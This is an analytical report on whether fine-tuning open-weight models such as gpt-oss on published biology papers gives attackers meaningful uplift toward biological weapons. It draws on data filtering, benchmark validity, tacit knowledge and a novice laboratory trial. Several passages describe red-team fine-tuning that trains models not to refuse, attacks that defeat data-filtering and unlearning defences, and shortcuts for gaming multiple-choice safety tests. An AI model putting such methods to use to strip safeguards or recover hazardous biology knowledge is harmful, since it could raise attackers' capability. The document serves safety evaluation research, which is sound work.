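Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to giving it a browser and training it not to refuse, and less to the specialised biology data. They give no exact breakdown, but this fits the research on retrieval, in which letting a model look things up helped more than training it on extra material.

The protocol test may even understate the value of browsing. OpenAI blocked certain websites during that test so that models couldn't find the answers there, but an attacker would have access to those sites. However, an attacker with a failed experiment is unlikely to find a web page that explains exactly what went wrong.

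METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a non-disclosure agreement before the release. It made 17 recommendations, one of which led OpenAI to add the protocols with deliberate mistakes. METR (2025) also pointed out that a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publish the new weights, which anyone could then use. Such a start-up is the kind of organisation most likely to train a model on a huge collection of papers, but OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case.

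### Half the biology data

The study contains one indirect test of what more papers might add. When OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss, it cut several biology-related datasets by about half, in addition to filtering out hazardous material. It did not make the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well as gpt-oss on general tests of science and mathematics.

Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology than gpt-oss. They gave both models the same training to reduce refusals, and the two performed about equally well on the biology tests, so gpt-oss was as good at biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers cautiously infer that attackers "may not be able to get quick wins" by giving gpt-oss more biology pretraining.

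If they are right, the open literature is less useful for fine-tuning than its size suggests. But several other things could explain the result.

The simplest is redundancy. Suppose that OpenAI kept each document with a probability of one half. A fact that appears in k documents then disappears completely with a probability of:

(1/2)^k

If half the documents are removed at random, the chance of losing a fact entirely is about 0.1% if it appears in ten documents and 50% if it appears in only one. Halving the data this way would keep nearly all of textbook biology but remove many obscure details, so scores on a test made up mostly of well-known facts would barely fall. OpenAI doesn't specify how it reduced the data. If it showed the model the same documents half as often, no facts would have been removed.

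Removing a whole subject is a much more drastic change, and *Deep Ignorance* found that it had a large effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering makes larger models lose more of their ability in the missing subject. The gpt-oss result is consistent with this because half the biology remained.

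Diminishing returns would also hide the effect of a cut. Singh and colleagues fitted their models' loss on correct answers to a standard formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the test. Halving D multiplies the middle term by 2^β and leaves the others unchanged. On one set of science questions β was about 0.26, so halving the data would raise that term by about 20%. If the term is already small, the total hardly changes. But the formula treats all of a model's training data together, and cutting data on one subject may have a different effect.

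Browsing may also have supplied some of the knowledge gpt-oss lacked. According to the model card, both gpt-oss and o4-mini could browse during at least the test with long written answers, and they may have been able to in this comparison too.

The biology tests may reward reasoning more than recall of stored facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions about many subjects, gpt-oss answered 16.8% correctly without a browser, and o4-mini answered 23.4%. OpenAI attributes the gap to smaller models knowing less about the world. But gpt-oss matched o4-mini on the biology tests.

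OpenAI built the two models separately, so they may differ in many ways besides the biology data. A cleaner experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on half as much biology data as the other, and ask both about facts that appear in only one or two papers.

Wallace and colleagues are unsure how far to take the result. In their limitations, they suggest that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world, and that restoring the documents they filtered out might achieve more than reinforcement learning did. This is compatible with the halving result, since the filtered documents could contain facts that the remaining biology material doesn't repeat. Rathi and Radford think a developer could put filtered material back into a model fairly efficiently, but that this would still be "quite expensive for an adversary".

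### When stored knowledge might still matter

Offline use is a weaker reason to train a model on papers than it first appears, because a model on a private computer with no internet connection can still search a local copy of them. The systems that Yang and Singh tested both worked from fixed collections of text, not the live web. Someone who had gathered enough papers to train a model would already have such a collection. However, a trained model is simpler to pass on than a model with a library and a search program attached.

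The case for training is stronger when an answer depends on many papers. In both experiments, the search program gave the model only four or five passages per question. If a conclusion depended on small details in thirty papers, a single search would probably miss most of them, especially if their wording didn't show that they were related. A model that had learned all thirty could in principle make the connection without knowing in advance which papers mattered.

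That advantage is still hypothetical. Yang and colleagues designed their questions to require several facts, and training on the text barely improved the scores, while retrieval improved them a lot. A browsing model can also search repeatedly and use what it finds in one paper to look for the next. But Yang and colleagues' questions needed only a few facts and had multiple-choice answers, so answering them is very different from reviewing a research field.

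Stored knowledge probably matters most for deciding what to look up. A model has to detect gaps in its knowledge, choose sensible search terms, and recognise poor sources. *From Memorization to Absorption* notes that the first step often fails when a model has just enough knowledge to give a confident wrong answer. This failure can be common. On SimpleQA without a browser, gpt-oss answered 78.2% of the questions wrongly and 16.8% correctly, so it declined to answer only about 5%.

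In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, Wallace and colleagues trained a separate version of gpt-oss to solve hacking challenges with a browser available. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Browsing seems to have helped much more in biology, where someone has written down the answers to more of the questions.

A model may need background knowledge to search well, but an attacker might not have to fine-tune it on papers, because pretraining has already given strong open-weight models a good deal of biology. In the study by Singh and colleagues, retrieval improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions most for the larger models with more pretraining. A stronger general model might therefore both know more and make better use of what it finds.

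An attacker can also fine-tune a model on papers and let it look them up. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites work by Balaguer and colleagues in which fine-tuning and retrieval worked well together, and the same combination defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on papers but tests it only without access to them could miss the most capable version. Testing the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without access to the papers, would show whether training adds anything that looking them up doesn't.

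## What does published science leave out?

A model that has learned a paper or looks it up gets only what the paper contains, which is seldom enough to repeat the work. Researchers who set out to repeat 193 published cancer experiments could not plan any of them from the paper alone. Models now answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most experts, which suggests that some of the missing knowledge is available elsewhere or can be worked out. But in the only large laboratory trial so far, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' chances of finishing the work.

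### Repeating an experiment from the paper

A paper needs less detail to give readers reasons to believe a result than to tell them how to reproduce it. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues, who ran the project, attribute missing detail in papers to word limits, authors' ideas about what is important, and a system that rewards exciting findings (*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 2021).

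The team read each paper and its supplements closely and tried to write a full protocol. All 193 experiments needed clarification from the original authors. Seventeen needed only a little, such as missing product numbers and instrument settings, while 39 needed a lot. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or didn't reply. When asked for details, one author wrote that "a standard procedure was used".

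A complete protocol didn't guarantee success either. Specialists reviewed and approved protocols for 87 experiments, and laboratories started 76 of them, often with materials from the original researchers. Of those 76, 51 needed changes to the procedure, and the laboratories could make all the necessary changes in only 21. The project finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. On average, it took almost four years from choosing a paper to having the replication accepted for publication.

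These numbers reflect a demanding standard, because the team wanted to copy each experiment closely enough to test the original claim. Someone who only wants a procedure to work can often substitute one product for another. Experienced laboratories can also fill small gaps with their usual methods, as the project's laboratories sometimes did, but the same gaps might stop a beginner, who has no such methods.

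The papers were all about cancer and dated from 2010 to 2012, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in virology or in more recent work. The project didn't cover chemistry, where the nearest equivalent to these gaps is the incomplete patent reactions described earlier.

### What else a corpus lacks

Papers also leave out much of what went wrong. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) covers 50 completed replication experiments, which tried to reproduce 158 results from earlier papers. Of those original results, 136 were positive and only 22 were null, meaning that the researchers had found no effect. The imbalance is partly because the replication project focused on experiments that supported each paper's main conclusions. But papers, like patents, still give a model few examples of failure, which it would need to help someone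 whose experiment isn't working.

Some published results are also wrong, or at least nobody else can reproduce them. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* describes how the drug companies Bayer and Amgen tried to repeat dozens of important findings. One company succeeded with 11% of them and the other with 25%. Neither said which findings it had tested or how, so it isn't clear how many of those they couldn't repeat were false and how many were true but poorly described.

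Evaluators can filter out papers labelled as retracted, but a false result that nobody has tried to repeat carries no such label. A model may learn that result during fine-tuning, and anyone who relies on it in a laboratory could lose weeks of work.

Converting papers to plain text removes the figures and often the supplementary files. For 27% of the experiments in the cancer project, the original paper gave the results only as representative images or graphs. A model trained on the text of those papers would get the captions and the authors' interpretation, but not the evidence. An evaluator could keep the figures for open-weight models that can process images, but published images tend to show experiments that worked.

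Review articles leave out even more. A review may reduce months of laboratory work to a sentence and a reference, so readers learn what a field has found but not how to do the work. Following the reference doesn't always help. Errington's team once needed a detailed protocol for making a material and found none in the original paper or the works it cited. A corpus with many reviews may contain a conclusion dozens of times and the method behind it only once, if at all.

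### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Longer methods sections would fill some of these gaps, but scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, use a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins to separate three kinds:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people haven't done so because they are unable or unwilling, or because it is impractical.
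- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a steady hand, which each person has to develop through practice.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from specialists in different fields working together, and no one member of the group has all of it.

Even simple manual skills can take time to learn. Jefferson and colleagues describe a group of amateur biologists in Manchester who found transferring tiny amounts of liquid the hardest part of one experiment. The more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to get the technique right.

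Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, interviewed the researchers behind a well-known experiment and found that one essential step depended on craft skills specific to their laboratory. The published protocols gave no sign that this step was difficult. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a visiting researcher spent about a year in that laboratory learning the technique. He eventually succeeded, but couldn't repeat it in his own laboratory.

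A missing temperature is easy to notice, but a protocol that leaves out a step learned through practice looks complete. The second kind of gap is worse for a model's user, because a beginner would not see that anything was missing, even if the model reproduced the protocol perfectly.

### What past weapons programmes found

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former US and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that governments have overestimated how easy biological weapons are to make because they think of them like nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is getting controlled material. Biological materials and equipment are easier to buy because they have many peaceful uses. She thinks the main obstacle to making biological weapons is knowledge, and that expertise in civilian biology doesn't transfer directly to weapons.

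She describes a Soviet institute that recruited leading civilian scientists. They needed about five years to develop the expertise, even with training from people who had already done such work elsewhere. Former US scientists told her that their programme, which started with no such experience, took about two decades to reach the same confidence. She also says that experience with one microbe is little help with another, so a group that fails and switches microbes has to start again.

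Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, concludes that success depended on how a programme organised and managed its work as well as on having the right knowledge. She found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made the problem worse, because keeping staff apart lowers the risk of discovery but stops them learning from each other.

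According to Patel's write-up of one of her talks, Kathleen Vogel argued that analysts who assess these threats concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. For example, a former Soviet weapons scientist told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in an interview that terrorists could easily make a weapon. When Ouagrham-Gormley asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he kept adding things they would have to know, until he decided it wasn't so simple.

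This history is good evidence that written science was not enough for those programmes, but weaker evidence about what a language model could add. There are only a few cases, and the groups that failed were often badly managed as well as short of knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the failures. State programmes presumably also wanted weapons reliable enough for military use, while a terrorist group might settle for much less.

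If knowledge is the main obstacle, a tool that supplied the missing knowledge would be more dangerous than one that helped with materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI is such a tool. As George Mason University (2024) summarises her view, new technologies create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve. Models have improved a great deal since then, but experiments are needed to show whether they can supply tacit knowledge.

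### Models that answer experts' questions

The main contrary evidence comes from tests of troubleshooting. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical laboratory methods and why experiments fail. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. A 2026 post by a METR researcher reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virology experts who took the test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties.

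Even experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that don't need images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a model can beat them and still get most of these questions wrong. The other 172 of the 279 questions do need images, which shows how much practical virology depends on looking at things. A high score on the text questions alone therefore covers less than half of the test.

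Models also do well on some other practical tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found them approaching or passing experts at spotting deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. However, gpt-oss did worse than experts on OpenAI's versions of that task.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with tacit-knowledge questions that it made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The writers tried to ask things that papers don't answer. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that to answer them, a person would have to contact a paper's authors, know people in the field, or have tried the protocol. OpenAI never published the questions, so the models can't have memorised them. Yet gpt-oss and every other model in the comparison did better than about four-fifths of the experts.

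This could happen in several ways. Somebody may have written the answer outside the research literature, for example in a manual or on a discussion forum. A model may be able to work out from general biology why a step would fail. The questions were also multiple choice, so some wrong options may have been easy to rule out. None of these explanations requires fine-tuning on papers, and if the first is right, more papers might not raise the scores much.

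Collins himself thinks people tend to give models too much credit for such results. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises his argument with Thorne that much of models' apparent progress comes from people writing down what they used to pass on in conversation. Collins and Thorne add that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly by talking in small groups of experts, which models can't currently join. The same review cites Budding, who argues that a model can have tacit knowledge, in one philosophical sense of the term, because of how its internal structure produces its answers.

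The two positions are compatible in practice. Models could be good at weak tacit knowledge, which someone can put into words, and still lack collective tacit knowledge. They may also be able to put some unwritten knowledge into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models analyzed records of experts' decisions and produced explicit steps that they could pass on to novices. That study wasn't about biology, and the method needs records of experts at work, which papers seldom provide.

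Written advice can't replace manual skill, but a laboratory robot sometimes can. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which joined pieces of DNA. Finding out whether models help with work done by hand requires testing people in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

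The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which used a harmless virus to model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but no teacher and no protocols. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

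Only four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without them. The table compares this with what people had expected.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

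A later analysis combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that a beginner with models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without them. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even some harm. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure, but it does suggest that these models did not make beginners several times more successful.

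Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

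More than half of the internet-only group grew cells without a teacher or a model, which counts against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Hong and colleagues had expected more people to fail, because researchers usually learn sterile technique, and how to recognise healthy cells, from someone more experienced.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may convey tacit skills better than text. If so, beginners can learn some of them from public sources, but a corpus of papers is poorly suited to teaching them.

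### Why good test scores helped so little

Beginners may not have been able to get the models' best answers. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, in precise technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. This mattered most for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

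Forty per cent of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, even though much of the work depended on what things looked like. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped. Participants' belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth.

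People with some training might gain more than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that a basic university education in biology would help people ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of a larger gain, but they could check only for the task of growing cells, and almost all their participants had very little experience.

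The trial's tasks were also easier in some ways than an attacker's would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. The trial therefore provides only limited evidence about a complete project, with or without models.

### Newer models and newer trials

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants had o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 from the start, and GPT-5 only for the last part of the study. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants in assembling DNA, but they can't practise a technique for a user.

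No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, from September 2026, still uses Hong and colleagues' trial as its evidence on laboratory work by beginners. It also cites a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, in which beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. This ratio is well above the range Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, which fits the idea that models help more with written problems than with practical work.

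In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial, in which models made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The METR researcher, who helped run the trial, wants a new trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

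His proposal assumes that a company can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. He acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. For those, a trial would have to come before the release to affect the decision. Researchers would also have to test a modified version of the model to learn much about the worst case, but none of the models that Hong and colleagues gave their participants had been fine-tuned on a corpus of papers.

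## How far can the test results be trusted?

A model's score may rise after fine-tuning on papers because it has learned more biology, become better at guessing, or trained on the papers the questions are based on. A score that stays the same doesn't prove the model is safe, because an attacker might use better data or methods. Written tests don't measure how much a model would help a person, so evaluators also have to test people using the model.

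### Guessing the answers

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing randomly. The correct answer is probably often the longest because question writers add details to make it strictly true.

O'Brien and colleagues used three models to build the robust version. Each model scored between 50% and 55% when it saw only the answer options and not the question. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions in the current public version, whereas three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20. Removing those 405 left 868 questions.

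The three models' overall scores imply that they would get only 27% to 34% of the remaining 868 questions right without seeing the question text. That is close to chance, but the researchers used the same three models to decide which questions to remove, so a different model might find clues that these three missed.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
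| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Their model with the strongest filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |

The guessable questions also measure some knowledge. Filtering biology out of the training data lowered scores by 24 percentage points on these questions and by about 9 points on the others, so the unfiltered model must have been using biology to guess. For example, if only one of four statements about mitochondria is true, a biology student can pick it without seeing the question. The robust version therefore removes some real tests of knowledge along with the shortcuts.

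In the harder format, the model can't look for the longest option or the odd one out, because a program scores each answer separately:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token i | the question and the answer so far)

Here n is the length of the answer. Without dividing by n, long answers would usually score lower than short ones, because every extra token lowers the total probability. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. At least 208 of the 405 guessable questions must remain in this version, though the model can no longer compare their options.

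The choice of test version can change which model scores higher. Google's Gemma-3 4B scores 8 points higher than the unfiltered model on the full test, but the two are level in the harder format. Llama 3.1 is about 3 points ahead of Tulu-3 8B, another open-weight model, on the full test and about 4 points behind it in the harder format. The harder format can miss facts a model has learned, because the model may give a low probability to the test's wording of them.

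An attack can also improve a model's test-taking without adding knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues searched for disturbances to the models' internal signals that would make them answer 32 practice questions correctly. The disturbances worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but not in the harder format. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning might have the same effect, so a gain that appears only in multiple choice is weak evidence of new knowledge.

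### Questions based on the training papers

The WMDP paper set includes some of the papers that the test questions came from. Li and colleagues haven't published which question came from which paper, so an evaluator can't simply drop the affected questions.

*SHRED* (2026), a study of methods for making models forget, estimated the overlap by searching the papers for words from the correct answers. For 92.9% of the WMDP-Bio questions, at least one word of seven or more letters from the correct answer appeared in the papers. This figure probably far overstates the share of questions the papers answer, because most biological terms will appear somewhere in 24,453 papers.

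The same search found matches for 46.1% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and the researchers checked five of these by hand. Only one of the matching documents taught anything relevant. In another, the shared word was "address", which meant a location in a computer's memory in the question and a network identifier in the document. The researchers concluded that the documents probably taught the answers to only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are very few to base this estimate on, and the researchers did not check any of the biology matches.

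Some overlap between the training papers and the sources of the test questions is fine if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model learned the contents of these papers. But people usually treat a WMDP-Bio score as a measure of knowledge of a much wider subject. A model trained on the sources of the questions may seem to know more about that subject than it does, like a student who knew in advance which chapters the exam would cover.

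A failure to improve is stronger evidence than a gain. If a model trains on papers that contain many of the test's answers and still does badly, a mismatch between the papers and the test can't explain the result. This makes the filtered models' low scores in *Deep Ignorance* more convincing than an equally large gain would have been.

WMDP-Bio has also been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen the questions and answers in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 as one of their three guessing models partly because its training data reportedly ended before then.

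### When fine-tuning fails

Even a convincing failure gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve:

highest score from any possible attack ≥ highest score from the attacks tried

If the best of four attempts scores 35%, the worst case is at least 35%, but nobody knows how much higher it is.

The gap could be large because an attacker has many choices. Casper and colleagues note that the result can depend on the data, the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) and the number of steps. Testing every combination would cost too much, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely skip. Attackers can also modify a model without fine-tuning it, for example by merging it with another model, and researchers have studied these methods much less.

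O'Brien and colleagues compared their fine-tuning runs with those in ten earlier studies. The longest run in each earlier study ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and in four studies it was 20 steps or fewer. A 20-step run can show that an attack works, but if the attack fails, that is almost no evidence that a longer one would fail too. A failure after O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps is much better evidence.

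Before fine-tuning a model on the papers, an evaluator can use the same method to teach it a harmless subject it doesn't know. If the model fails to learn from either, the problem is probably the training method, and the result is only weak evidence about the papers.

### From small models and medicine to the real case

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also cite research in which language models inferred facts that no single training document stated. If large models are better at this, experiments on small ones could underestimate how much large models would learn from a collection of papers, unless the large models had already learned most of it.

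WMDP-Bio might not detect a gain in a strong model. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on it in 2024, which left only about 18 points to gain, and some of the questions it missed may be ambiguous or wrong. Today's best open-weight models probably score at least that high before fine-tuning. Evaluators need harder questions for these models, because otherwise a model could learn a lot from the papers with little change in its score.

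The medical experiments may not show how easily a model would learn a narrow subject related to weapons, because medicine is so broad. Casper and colleagues think that filtering out a whole field of science protects a model against fine-tuning better than filtering out a niche topic does. The medical results could therefore underestimate the risk.

### Papers the model has already read

If a model learned from the papers in pretraining, its score before fine-tuning already includes some of the benefit. An evaluator who sees little gain from fine-tuning might then wrongly conclude that the papers would not help an attacker.

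The opposite error can happen if a developer has tried to make the model forget the subject. In one *SHRED* experiment, researchers fine-tuned several models on the same 40 harmless examples and measured the probability they gave to correct answers, from 0 to 1. That probability rose by 0.47 and 0.67 in models that had learned the material and then been put through one of two older forgetting methods, but by only 0.05 in a model that had never seen the material. Most of the gain in the first two models was therefore recovered knowledge, but without the third model for comparison it would have looked like new learning.

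### Isolating what the papers add

A fair test needs three copies of the same model. The evaluator trains one on relevant papers and another on the same amount of text from unrelated papers, with the same settings, and leaves the third unchanged. The difference between the two trained copies shows what the content of the relevant papers added. The difference between the copy trained on unrelated papers and the unchanged copy shows the effect of training itself, including practice with scientific writing and the recovery of suppressed knowledge.

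O'Brien and colleagues' run on Wikipedia text was a partial control, because Wikipedia articles differ from research papers in style as well as subject. Papers from another field would be a better control.

The evaluator also needs two sets of new questions, one about the papers used for training and one about papers on the same subjects that the evaluator held back. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

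| Copy of the model | Questions about the training papers | Questions about held-back papers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50% | 50% |
| Trained on unrelated papers | 53% | 53% |
| Trained on relevant papers | 65% | 55% |

Here, fine-tuning on the relevant papers raised scores by 12 points on questions about the papers' own contents but by only 2 points on questions about the wider subject. A test like WMDP-Bio mixes the two kinds of question in unknown proportions, so its score could rise by anywhere from 2 to 12 points.

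The evaluator could rule out earlier exposure by using papers published after the model's pretraining data ended and asking only about findings that were new in them. Alternatively, the evaluator could use a model whose pretraining data is known, such as one of those O'Brien and colleagues released.

The test also has to be large enough to detect a small gain. The standard error of a score, a measure of its random variation, is:

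√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 43% on 868 questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the score is uncertain by about 3.3 points either way. Comparing the copies question by question reduces this uncertainty, because they all answer the same easy and hard questions. Fine-tuning each copy several times would show how much the results vary from run to run.

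### Testing people

This comparison would show what a model knows, but a user may gain much less than the model's score suggests, as many beginners did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. It is hard for an evaluator to decide how much help is enough to matter.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, proposed criteria for judging how much a model helps people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. They tried the criteria on an unreleased model, recruiting 527 people with limited training in the relevant science to plan a fictional attack.

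One group planned with an ordinary search engine and another with the model. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues set their thresholds in advance. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. A separate threshold was met if experts rated at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction.

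| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological plans got almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but the model made a material difference only to the radiological ones. Meeting the expert-level threshold doesn't show that the model improved a plan, because the threshold involves no comparison with people who lacked the model. Knowledge tests have the same limitation.

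A finding of "no material uplift" can still include some help. Each group had only about 45 people for each type of weapon, and smaller improvements don't count under the rule, nor do those found only in new plans or only in revised ones. In chemistry, the model improved some of the non-scientific parts of revised plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate how likely they were to succeed.

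Amazon added safeguards after the study, and the researchers report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again. In a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, participants would need to use a version without such safeguards.

Evaluators could use the same design to test whether fine-tuning on papers helps users. They would give one group the original model and another the fine-tuned one, then compare the groups' plans. Such a study would be expensive, so they would probably run it only if cheaper knowledge tests showed a gain.

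### Compared with what, and when?

Gupta and colleagues compared their model with a search engine, so the uplift they found may include help that people could already get from other AI models. To estimate marginal risk, an evaluator would also need a group using the best open-weight model already available. The evaluator should give both models the same papers, training and search tools. Otherwise the new model may look more dangerous just because it had more preparation.

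The result will soon be out of date. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, while Epoch AI, a research institute, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. The estimates may measure the gap differently, so it may not have narrowed. But if the gap is about four months, abilities found only in closed models when a developer starts testing may be freely available soon after the developer releases its model.

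A model's marginal risk usually falls as other models catch up, but a low marginal risk can hide a rise in total risk. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises a beginner's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous one. Every developer could say its model added little, yet the tenth model would put the chance ten points above the starting level. To measure this increase, evaluators need to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine alone, as well as with the latest models.

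The risk from an open-weight model can also grow after its release, even though the original weights stay the same. Someone may find a better way to fine-tune it, or connect it to a search tool that didn't exist when the developer tested it. Evaluators would have to repeat the test with the new method or tool to measure how much it changes the risk.

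## Can restricting publication or data still help?

Restrictions can do little about papers that are already public. They are more likely to work for detailed pathogen data that nobody has produced yet, because an attacker can't download it. The debate covers three measures: limiting what scientists publish, limiting who can get research data, and leaving public material out of an AI model's training.

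### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011, a Dutch team and an American team submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about changes that could allow H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that someone might copy the work, or that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory.

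In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised both journals to publish the general findings and leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The board had never asked for this before. The editors were willing to consider it if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full papers. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the missing details.

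In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both journals had published their papers by the end of June.

The dispute delayed the papers by several months, but all of their contents eventually became public. One team had presented its results at a conference before the board gave its opinion. By the time a paper reaches a journal, colleagues, reviewers and funders may already know what is in it, so it is hard for an editor to keep it secret. Patent offices can keep information secret more easily because they can issue legally binding secrecy orders before publication.

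### Current US rules

The US government issued its first oversight policy for dual-use research of concern in 2012, and added to it or replaced it in 2014, 2017 and 2024. A new policy dated 20 July 2026 replaces all of these (United States Government, 2026). The older rules required extra review for risky experiments, but the new policy bans federal funding for those it calls "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

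The ban covers any experiment that could seriously harm society and that is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. Agencies can fund a borderline project only after a new independent body has reviewed it and advised that it falls outside the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

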